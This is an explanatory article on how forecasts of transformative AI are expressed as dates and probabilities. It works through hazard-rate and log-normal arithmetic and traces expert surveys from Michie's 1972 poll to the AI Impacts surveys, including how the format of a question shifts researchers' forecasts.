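# Stating the odds of transformative AI by a given year: how such probabilities are expressed and elicited, and why dates and probabilities diverge

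## What it means to give a date and a probability

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters usually choose a narrower event to stand in for that change, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. They may state the result as "AGI by 2040" or as "a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2040". The first version leaves out the probability, and the speaker could have had almost any in mind: 10 percent for a warning that AGI might come that early, 50 percent for a best guess, or 90 percent for a date by which the speaker is nearly sure of it.

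The probability is easily lost when a forecast is restated. At Davos in 2026, a moderator reminded Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of his forecast from the year before, a 50 percent chance of a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans by the end of the decade. He replied that he was still on the same kind of timeline, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and saw 2029 as a possibility. Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026) states simply that he expects AGI to arrive by 2030. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as seeing a "very good chance" within five years, which could mean 60 percent or 85 percent.

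These statements need not contradict one another, but someone who saw only the magazine's version might well think Hassabis puts the probability far above 50%. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, reported in October that Hassabis now thinks AGI may arrive in two to three years, down from three to five. Without a probability on either range, nobody can work out how much more confident he has become that AGI will exist by 2030.

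### The percentage as a degree of belief

The probability in such a forecast is a credence. *The Dutch Book Arguments* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes a credence as a measure of how strongly a person believes a claim, which people report when they say they are 99.9 percent confident that it is raining outside.

Philosophers have tried to define such a probability in terms of betting. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents an analysis from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person has a credence of 40 percent in an event if 40 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This analysis has several problems. She may refuse to bet, or her buying price may differ from her selling price because her opinion is vaguer than a single number. The event may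 also change what the winnings are worth to her. The Encyclopedia mentions a man in Britain who, at the time of the August 1999 solar eclipse, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Bets on transformative AI have a milder form of the same problem, since a dollar may be worth much more or much less to its owner after such an upheaval. One solution is to ask only what price she considers fair, whether or not she would bet.

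AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all, and some theorists have denied that a single event can have a probability because they define probability as a frequency in a long series of trials. Richard von Mises, who defended the strictest form of this view, held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. On his view, "40 percent by 2040" is also meaningless, as are the odds on the next election. The objection doesn't apply to a credence, which describes the forecaster's confidence, because a person can be more or less confident about something that will never recur.

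One drawback is that no single outcome can refute a forecast of 40 percent. It would not prove the forecaster wrong if AGI arrived in 2035, or if 2041 began without it. Only a track record across many forecasts can show whether her percentages deserve trust. About 40 percent of the things to which she gave a 40 percent chance should have happened.

### One curve, read in two directions

Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2040 also has some view, perhaps a hazy one, about 2030 and 2060. Together these views make up a cumulative curve, which statisticians write as F(t), that gives the probability that AGI has arrived by each future year t. The curve starts near zero and climbs, but it may never reach 100 percent.

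The usual one-number summaries come from this curve. A quantile is the year at which the curve reaches a chosen probability, so the 10 percent quantile is the year by which the forecaster gives the event one chance in ten. The median year is the 50 percent quantile, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The modal year is the year in which the event is most likely to happen, which is where the curve rises most. The mean year is the average of all possible arrival years, each weighted by its probability. Forecasters seldom quote the mean, because a small chance of a very late arrival makes it much later, and any chance of "never" makes it infinite. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a related problem with averaging the years that different respondents give. No answer can be earlier than today, but there is no limit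 on how late one can be, so the latest answers dominate the average.

A researcher can learn someone's curve by asking for the probability that the event will have happened by a given year (a fixed-year question) or for the year by which that probability reaches a given level (a fixed-probability question). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used both formats in a survey of machine-learning researchers, asking either for the chance of an event within 10, 25 and 50 years or for the years by which that chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent.

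A forecast can be drawn as a curve on a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side. A person answers the fixed-year question by finding the curve's probability at a given year, and the fixed-probability question by finding the year when the curve reaches a given probability. Either way, the result is a point such as (2040, 40 percent), which is the same whichever half the researcher supplied. Grace and colleagues call the two formats logically equivalent, except that a short survey will sample different points with each, but their respondents did not answer as if the formats were equivalent.

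Summaries of the same forecast can differ widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

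The mode also depends on the size of the intervals into which the dates are grouped. Ord groups Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term and gets 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. The next term is the most likely, even though the most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current one. The median is the same whatever intervals are used.

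Ord doubts that any one number can represent a curve like this. He argues that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean between three and five, whereas Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance of arrival within a year and another 10 percent chance of a wait of more than 25. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that the predicted event has not happened, rather than as the median, as academics may hope. When there is room for only one sentence, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20 and 80 percent, rather than the median alone.

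### Forty percent by 2040, worked through

Suppose that at the start of January 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 40 percent chance by the end of 2040, fourteen years on. Her median year does not follow from that pair, since it says nothing about how the rest of the curve runs. The simplest tool for filling in the rest is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers use it for the failure of components. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in a statistics handbook for engineers, gives the formula for a hazard h that stays constant:

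F(t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

Here t is the number of years since the start, exp is the exponential function, and exp(−ht) is the probability that the event has not happened yet. The only unknown is h, so one date and its probability are enough to determine it. Setting F(14) to 0.40 leaves exp(−14h) = 0.60, and taking the natural logarithm (ln) gives h = −ln(0.60)/14 = 0.0365, or about 3.65 percent a year. The median is the time at which exp(−ht) falls to one half, which is ln 2/h, or 19.0 years, at the very end of 2045.

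Other summaries of her curve fall far from that date. She reaches 10 percent in late 2029 and 90 percent in early 2090. Her mean year is 2054, which is 1/h, or 27.4 years, out. Her modal year is 2027, because with a constant hazard the chance of arrival in each year is a fixed share of the probability that remains, and that remainder shrinks. The chance is 3.6 percent in 2027 and 2.2 percent in 2040. She could name 2027, 2045 or 2054 as "her" year without changing her forecast. The word "by" is also ambiguous. If she meant the start of 2040 instead of the end, the same 40 percent would put her median in August 2044.

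A constant hazard is convenient, but Patrick Breheny, in his lectures on survival analysis at the University of Iowa, calls it overly simplistic for many situations. The forecasts that Ord reproduces have a different shape, with a peak some years off followed by a long tail. The method also works when the hazard changes over time. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the probability that the event has not happened by time t as exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to t. A forecaster who specifies the hazard at every moment can therefore calculate the whole probability curve.

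The forecaster's 40 percent means that the hazard accumulated by the end of 2040 totals 0.511. Her median comes when the total reaches ln 2, or 0.693, which requires another 0.182. At 3.65 percent a year that takes five years, so her median is the end of 2045. If she thinks the hazard will double after 2040, perhaps because AI systems will by then be doing much of the research, it takes two and a half years, and her median is mid-2043. If she thinks the easy gains will have run out and the hazard will drop to 1 percent a year, it takes a little over eighteen years, and her median is early 2059. She gives 40 percent by 2040 in all three cases, but the earliest and latest medians are almost sixteen years apart.

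All of this assumes that AGI comes eventually. A forecaster may want to leave some probability for "never", because people might decide not to build it, or a catastrophe might intervene, or the goal might prove out of reach. Her curve then levels off below 100 percent. Suppose she gives "never" 30 percent and assumes a constant hazard within the remaining 70:

F(t) = 0.70 × (1 − exp(−ht))

Reaching 40 percent by the end of 2040 now requires a higher hazard, about 6.05 percent a year, and the curve crosses 50 percent in September 2047.

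Because she puts 55 percent on "never", her curve cannot rise above 45 percent. It can still reach 40 percent by 2040, but it will not reach 50 percent in any year, so she has no median year. If a questionnaire asks "By what year is there a 50 percent chance?" and accepts only a year, she cannot answer truthfully, though she could easily answer "What is the chance by 2040?"

The curves behind these medians also differ at later dates, as a reading at the end of 2050 shows.

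| What the forecaster believes besides "40 percent by the end of 2040" | Chance by the end of 2050 | Median year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 58% | end of 2045 |
| Hazard doubles after 2040 | 71% | mid-2043 |
| Hazard drops to 1 percent a year after 2040 | 46% | early 2059 |
| 30 percent chance of "never", constant hazard otherwise | 54% | September 2047 |
| 55 percent chance of "never", constant hazard otherwise | 44% | none |

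Readers more often face the opposite problem, a year with no probability beside it. If "AGI by 2040" is somebody's median and the hazard is constant, the hazard is ln 2/14, or 4.95 percent a year, and the 40 percent date falls 10.3 years out, in the spring of 2037. That is a fairly mild difference from a forecast of 40 percent by 2040. Whether 2040 was meant as a median matters much more. The same arithmetic puts the median in 2119 if the speaker meant 2040 as a 10 percent date, and in early 2031 if the speaker meant it as a 90 percent date.

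### Rules that a set of forecasts must obey

A forecaster's curve can take many shapes, but it must follow the rules of probability. Philosophers call credences coherent when they follow these rules.

A forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive by a given year cannot coherently be lower for a later year than for an earlier one, because whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2045. Suppose someone gives 45 percent by 2040 and 40 percent by 2045. At those odds she would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives by 2040, and would sell for 40 cents a ticket worth a dollar if it arrives by 2045. She would then lose money whatever happened. If AGI arrives by 2040, she wins a dollar but owes it to the buyer of the other ticket, so she loses five cents. She also loses five cents if it arrives after 2045 or never, because neither ticket pays. If it arrives between 2041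 and 2045, she owes a dollar and wins nothing, so she loses $1.05.

Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem that anyone whose betting prices violate the probability calculus is open to a Dutch book, and the converse, that nobody can make one against a person whose prices conform to it. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who noted the theorem in the 1920s, added that a person who broke these laws would choose differently depending on how the options were worded, which he thought absurd. His remark applies fairly well to people who change their forecast when a researcher asks for a year instead of a probability.

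The rule about years is a case of a more general rule that an event can never be more likely than another event it implies. In Pettigrew's example, nobody should be more confident of a sea-level rise of over two metres in the next hundred years than of a rise of over one metre. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes a man who breaks the rule by being 60 percent confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist but only 30 percent confident that she is an astrophysicist. The essay grants that his credences seem irrational but argues that the betting argument fails to establish what is wrong with them, so philosophers dispute the proof.

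In AI forecasting, the rule applies when one milestone implies another. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. If an occupation is made up of tasks, then HLMI implies FAOL, and anyone who gives HLMI a 40 percent chance by 2040 has to give FAOL at least 40 percent by then. The rule doesn't apply to milestones whose definitions merely overlap, which is one reason a forecast should include its definition.

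Conditional probabilities must be consistent with unconditional ones, because the probability of both A and B is P(B) × P(A given B). The forecaster who leaves 30 percent for "never" could just as accurately say that AGI, if it ever comes, has a 57 percent chance of coming by 2040, since 0.70 × 0.57 ≈ 0.40. Her conditional median, assuming AGI comes at some point, is mid-2038, nine years earlier than her unconditional median.

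The contrast is starker for the forecaster who puts 55 percent on "never". Her conditional median is mid-2031, and she has no unconditional median. If an editor cuts the words "if it ever comes", readers will think she expects AGI in about five years, when she actually thinks it will probably never exist.

A forecaster can use the same division to update her probabilities when time passes without news. If she gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50 percent chance by 2045, she has put 10 percent on the five years in between. If AGI has not arrived by January 2041 and she has learned nothing else relevant, those 10 points are now out of a remaining 60, so her probability of AGI in the next five years should be about 17 percent.

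Coherence is a weak requirement on degrees of belief, roughly as consistency is on ordinary beliefs. A person can be consistent and still badly wrong, and two coherent people can hold probability curves that barely overlap because they read the evidence differently.

People with much the same curve can also appear to disagree. One may quote the mode and another the median. Respondents asked for a year tend to answer differently from those asked for a probability. People use "AGI" for events that differ greatly in difficulty. Survey researchers have to combine hundreds of curves into one, and Adamczewski found that the result depends heavily on whether they take the mean or the median. Headlines also tend to omit conditions such as "if it happens this century".

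## From single dates to three probabilities, 1972 to 2014

The earliest known poll on human-level AI collected dates without probabilities. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show the intelligence of an adult human. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results in 1973 but gave few details of the method. It is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts.

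Michie's graph has points at 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent, which add up to 62. These are probably numbers of people, since *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 respondents. Either way, about 29 percent of the answers were 20 years or less, 31 percent were 50 years and 40 percent were more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

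Grace points out that this median wait was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. She adds that the answer options were far apart, so some people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

In the poll, 29 percent of respondents picked a date no later than 1992 for human-level AI, but that figure is not a probability that any of them gave. Each may have been nearly certain of the date or barely persuaded of it. If all the respondents had assigned the same probabilities to each date, with a 29 percent chance by 1992, they would presumably all have picked the same answer, one later than 1992.

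A 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field, had the same limitation. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", so respondents could not say, for example, that such machines had a 20 percent chance of ever existing. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never", according to results that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers.

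Individual authors also tended to name one year. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec among those whose forecasts later researchers built on. Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in conversation. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 a machine would fool the test's judges 30 percent of the time, but he gave no probability that such a machine would exist by then.

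### One year for each author

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to compare decades of such statements. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had assembled a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities. Armstrong went through the 95 and reduced each to a single year, which he called a median estimate, using these rules:

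| What the author gave | The year Armstrong recorded |
| --- | --- |
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50 percent chance | That year |
| The opinions of several experts | The median expert's year |
| A date only for partial AI, or only for superintelligence | That date, without correction |

Converting some statements into a single date required judgement. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, becomes 2015 if it describes a range and 2030 if it describes an end date.

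Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' dates were often fifty years apart. They also found that predictions clustered between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing. That range included 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. The data did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the end of the author's expected life.

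They concluded that experts had shown no particular skill at this task. Research on expert judgement had led them to expect this, because people judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received such feedback.

The data support this conclusion only moderately. Grace (2016) reported an error in the paper, and AI Impacts later reworked the dataset, removing some entries that did not seem to be about general AI and adding others. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports 65 predictions instead of 95, with a mean date of 2046 instead of 2040.

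The conversion also lost information, most obviously the probability. Under these rules Kurzweil's "by 2029" becomes a median of 2029, even if he meant that he was nearly sure it would happen by then. This matters for the finding about disagreement, because two authors with the same beliefs could name years fifty years apart if one gave a 10 percent date and the other a 90 percent date. In a 2009 poll of AGI researchers, the median dates for those two probabilities were 55 years apart. Most authors who name a year probably mean something closer to a best guess, so this is unlikely to explain all of the spread, but the converted dates don't show how much it explains.

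The rule for groups of experts also had a drawback. It counted a whole poll as one prediction, so Michie's sixty-odd respondents had no more weight than one journalist. A reader commenting on Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* worried that this threw away valuable data. Grace notes that Michie's respondents outnumbered all the other pre-2005 predictions in the dataset. The dataset also seems to have included the poll twice by accident, because other researchers had reprinted it.

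AI Impacts (2015) used a different rule that keeps more of what an author said. It records up to two dates for each statement: the earliest by which the statement implies that AI is likely, and the latest at which it implies that AI is still unlikely. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not exist in 2050" gives 2050 for "still unlikely" and no date for "likely", because AI could still arrive in 2060 or never.

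### Three dates from one curve

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a forecast detailed enough for readers to reconstruct the whole probability curve. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

A waiting time is log-normal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. The waiting time itself then has a lopsided curve, with a peak and a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix its shape: μ, the average of the logarithm, and σ, its standard deviation. The three usual summaries are:

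mode = exp(μ − σ²)

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's mode is 14 years after 2011, and his mean is 17 years after. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ and leaves exp(3σ²/2) = 17/14, so σ² is 0.129 and σ is 0.36. The median is the mode multiplied by exp(σ²), or 14 × 1.138 = 15.9 years, which rounds to 2027. The starting year makes almost no difference; counting from 2009 also gives 2027.

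Legg could therefore have given three journalists three different dates for AGI and been honest with each. His curve puts the probability of AGI at about 36 percent by 2025, 50 percent by 2027 and 57 percent by 2028. These dates are close together because the curve is narrow, rising from 10 percent by 2021 to 90 percent by 2036.

Legg seems to have been less certain than the formula implies. In a written interview from the same period, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, assuming no global catastrophe. His 50 percent date is within a year of the calculated median, but his 90 percent date is fourteen years later than the log-normal curve's. A mode and a mean describe where most of a forecast lies, and the late tail therefore depends on the choice of formula.

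The forecast had already lost detail in the retelling. In his December 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg described a prediction he had held for ten years. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, summarised it as "around the year 2025 to 2028", with a 90 percent interval from 2018 to 2036, but put only "2025!" in the headline. Armstrong's rule for ranges would turn "2025 to 2028" into 2026, which is not the mode, median or mean of Legg's curve.

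Legg still uses 2028, though for a different event. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by "minimal AGI" he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, three to six years later.

### Years at 10, 50 and 90 percent

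By the time of Legg's 2011 post, researchers had begun asking groups of people for dates at several probabilities instead of a single date. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported a survey of people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build general AI. Respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. For passing a Turing test, the median answers were 2020, 2040 and 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014).

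The 50 percent date depended considerably on the milestone. It was 2030 for an AI that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Funding mattered less, as respondents' dates moved by only a few years when they imagined an extra $100 billion, or $1 billion on the forms that contained a typing error.

The survey had only 21 respondents, including six PhD students and a patent attorney, according to AI Impacts, which thinks that people at such a conference were probably more optimistic than most about human-level AI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a 2011 conference a similar question and got later medians of 2028 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2150 for 90 percent.

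Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll between November 2012 and the middle of 2013. They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. This is an easier target than the HLMI of the later AI Impacts surveys, which covers every task. Müller and Bostrom later admitted they should have defined "most". One expert told them he could not say what a typical human was, but they persuaded him to reply anyway.

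Respondents first said which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, a question meant partly to make them think about what HLMI required before dating it. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that HLMI would exist, assuming science continued "without major negative disruption". For each probability, they could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

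Müller and Bostrom invited four groups. Two consisted of people who had attended conferences that they had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI. They also invited the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. The medians were:

| Group | Replies | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
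| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The well-known 2040 date is the median of all replies. Only the AGI group, which supplied 42 percent of the replies, had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. If the proportions of the four groups had been different, the overall median could easily have been close to 2050. That is presumably why Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives a one in two chance "around 2040-2050".

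They also worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely had not replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. Two expected HLMI earlier than the median for their group and one later, but three answers are too few to show whether skeptics were less likely to reply.

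### What happened to "never"

Two people ticked "never" for the 10 percent question, seven for the 50 percent question and 28, or 16.5 percent of respondents, for the 90 percent question. Ticking "never" for the 90 percent question means only that the respondent gives HLMI a less than 90 percent chance of ever arriving, such as 85 percent.

Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of both the means and the medians. A mean cannot include "never", but a median can, by treating it as later than any year. Counting the seven such answers at 50 percent would hardly change the median, because the middle of the list would shift by only a few places. Counting the 28 at 90 percent could change it considerably. If the other 142 respondents all gave a year, the median would move to about the 60th percentile of those years, probably somewhat later than 2075.

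The latest dates had a large influence on the means. The mean year for a 50 percent chance was 2081, more than forty years after the median. A single respondent choosing 5000 instead of 2040 would have raised that mean by about 18 years, but an answer of "never" would have been excluded from the calculation.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In the opening question, almost 18 percent of respondents, or about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only two, however, said the probability of HLMI would never reach 10 percent. Either most of the others read the option loosely or their views were inconsistent.

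### From an even chance to an expectation

The 2040 result means that half of the respondents who named a year put the 50 percent probability at about 2040 or earlier. The respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, and some may have changed their minds since.

The wording became stronger as the result was retold, starting in the paper itself. The abstract gives "a one in two chance", but in the discussion Müller and Bostrom write that AI systems will "probably (over 50%)" reach overall human ability by 2040 to 2050. They have changed an even chance to a probable event and "most human professions" to overall human ability. They also say that experts think superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades.

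That last claim draws on a question about superintelligence, for which Müller and Bostrom reversed the format, supplying the number of years and asking for the probability. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of it, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom used each format for a different event, so their data cannot show whether people give consistent answers in both formats.

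The popular blog Wait But Why gave the dates labels that were easier to remember. In its account, which Ogilvy reprinted, 2022 is the "median optimistic year", 2040 the "median realistic year" and 2075 the "median pessimistic year". The account includes the percentages in brackets, but a reader who remembers only the labels will think that the experts' realistic forecast was 2040. It also says that the median participant thinks AGI more likely than not within 25 years, although the answer was exactly 50 percent. It expands HLMI as "Human Level Machine Intelligence", a phrase that Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid.

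Dropping the bracketed percentage also leaves only "experts expect human-level AI by 2040". If no such AI existed in 2041, someone reading that would conclude that the experts had been wrong, even though the respondents had given about a 50% chance that it would not arrive by 2040.

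## Asking for a year or for a probability: the survey experiments since 2016

In surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts and its university collaborators tested whether the format of a question changes the forecast, which Müller and Bostrom's poll could not show. They asked comparable groups about the same event, asking one group for its probability by fixed years and the other for the years by which it would reach fixed probabilities. In all three surveys, the people who gave probabilities forecast later arrival.

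### One event, two questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The researchers randomly assigned half of the respondents to fixed-year questions and the other half to fixed-probability questions. To avoid confusing people, they kept each respondent on one format for the whole survey, whether the question was about folding laundry, the work of a surgeon or HLMI.

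AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the HLMI question. Both halves of the respondents read the same definition and instructions. They were asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. One half then gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats gave three points on a cumulative probability curve for each respondent.

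For most other milestones, the fixed years were 10, 20 and 50. The 40 in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so the surveys would stay comparable. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper on the 2016 survey, which gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50.

The three surveys drew on authors at leading AI conferences and, in 2023, one journal:

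| Survey | People invited | Responses | Answers on HLMI | Fixed-year forecasts compared with the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | 352 (21 percent) | 259 | Later, by a factor of about 1.4 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | 738 (17 percent) | 461 | Later |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal in 2022 | 2,778 (15 percent) | 1,714 | Later, by a factor of 2 |

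The 2016 factor comes from a regression on individual answers and the 2023 factor from pooled curves, so the two don't show that the gap has grown. For 2022, Grace and colleagues report the direction of the difference but not its size.

Baobao Zhang, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, ran a related survey with other colleagues in 2019. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, and 524 took part. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that the outcome of HLMI would be extremely good and a 2 percent chance that it would be extremely bad. Grace and colleagues compare these answers with their own results but do not use the survey as evidence on question format.

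With response rates of 15 to 21 percent, the respondents may not represent AI researchers in general. In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Low response matters much less for the comparison between formats. The invitations described the survey vaguely, and people presumably decided to take part before knowing which format they would get, so any bias in who responded should affect both halves equally.

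There is little sign in the 2023 survey that one question format drove away more people than the other, which could still have made the two halves differ. Of the respondents, 95 percent finished the survey. After the researchers discarded unusable answers, 837 people remained in the fixed-year group for HLMI and 875 in the fixed-probability group.

### The first results, in 2016

The researchers saw the difference before the 2016 survey began, when they tested their questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that these workers, like the experts after them, consistently gave later forecasts when asked for the probability by a given year. The effect is therefore probably not specific to machine-learning researchers, although AI Impacts reports only its direction in these tests and calls the overall evidence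 modest.

In the main survey, Grace and colleagues found that the format affected the answers to every question that asked for a forecast, including those about 32 narrow milestones. Respondents thought 20 of these milestones were more likely than not to be reached within ten years.

They also estimated the size of the effect for HLMI by regressing the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years until HLMI on question format, gender, citations, seniority and region of undergraduate study. The coefficient for the fixed-probability format was −0.34. Because the scale is logarithmic, this format multiplies the number of years by exp(−0.34), or 0.71. A respondent who would have said 50 years in the fixed-year format would, on average, have said about 36 in the fixed-probability format.

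This estimate is not very precise. The p-value was 0.044, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 1 percent to one of about 49 percent. The 2016 regression would be weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing because the same difference appeared in the pilots, in the other questions, and later in two larger surveys.

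In the same regression, forecasts differed far more by region than by question format. Respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI nearly three times as far off as those who had studied in Asia. The regional difference is only a correlation, however, and could reflect many other differences between respondents, whereas the researchers assigned the question format.

### "In 20 years": 30 percent or 50 percent

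The 2023 survey is the best test because it had more than six times as many answers about HLMI as the 2016 one. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached 50 percent in 2040 for the fixed-probability group and in 2057 for the fixed-year group. The well-known 2047 result comes from averaging the curves from both groups together.

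Some of that gap could in principle come from the curve fitting, since the two formats supply different points and the researchers had to fill in the rest. Adamczewski published the answers as respondents gave them, before any fitting:

| Question about HLMI in 2023 | Median answer | Middle 70 percent of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance within 10 years | 10 percent | 0 to 50 percent |
| Chance within 20 years | 30 percent | 4 to 75 percent |
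| Chance within 40 years | 50 percent | 10 to 95 percent |
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |

The researchers gave one group a date 20 years away and asked for a probability, and the median answer was 30 percent. They gave the other group a probability of 50 percent and asked for a date, and the median answer was 20 years away.

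A median of percentages can fairly be compared with a median of years. If half of a group gives 20 years or less for a 50 percent chance, then half should give at least 50 percent when asked about 20 years. Two groups with the same opinions would therefore have the same median curve, whichever way the researchers asked. Averages don't have this property. The average answer for a 90 percent chance was about 457,000 years because the researchers entered "never" as 100 million years, and four such answers among 875 would be enough to produce that average.

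Surprisingly few respondents typed "never" in 2023: four, compared with the 28 who ticked it in Müller and Bostrom's much smaller poll. The two surveys used different definitions and polled different people, and the 2023 respondents had to type the word into a field meant for a number. Some who doubted that HLMI would ever become 90 percent likely may have typed a distant year instead.

The fixed-year group's median dates were exactly twice as far away as the other group's wherever the table allows a comparison. They were 10 years away rather than 5 for a 10 percent probability, and 40 years rather than 20 for 50 percent.

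The gap also appears among the most skeptical and the most confident respondents, so it does not come from a handful of extreme answers. All but the most skeptical 15 percent gave HLMI at least a 10 percent chance within 40 years in the fixed-year format, and within 20 years in the fixed-probability format. The most confident 15 percent gave it at least even odds within 10 years in the fixed-year format, and within 7 in the fixed-probability format.

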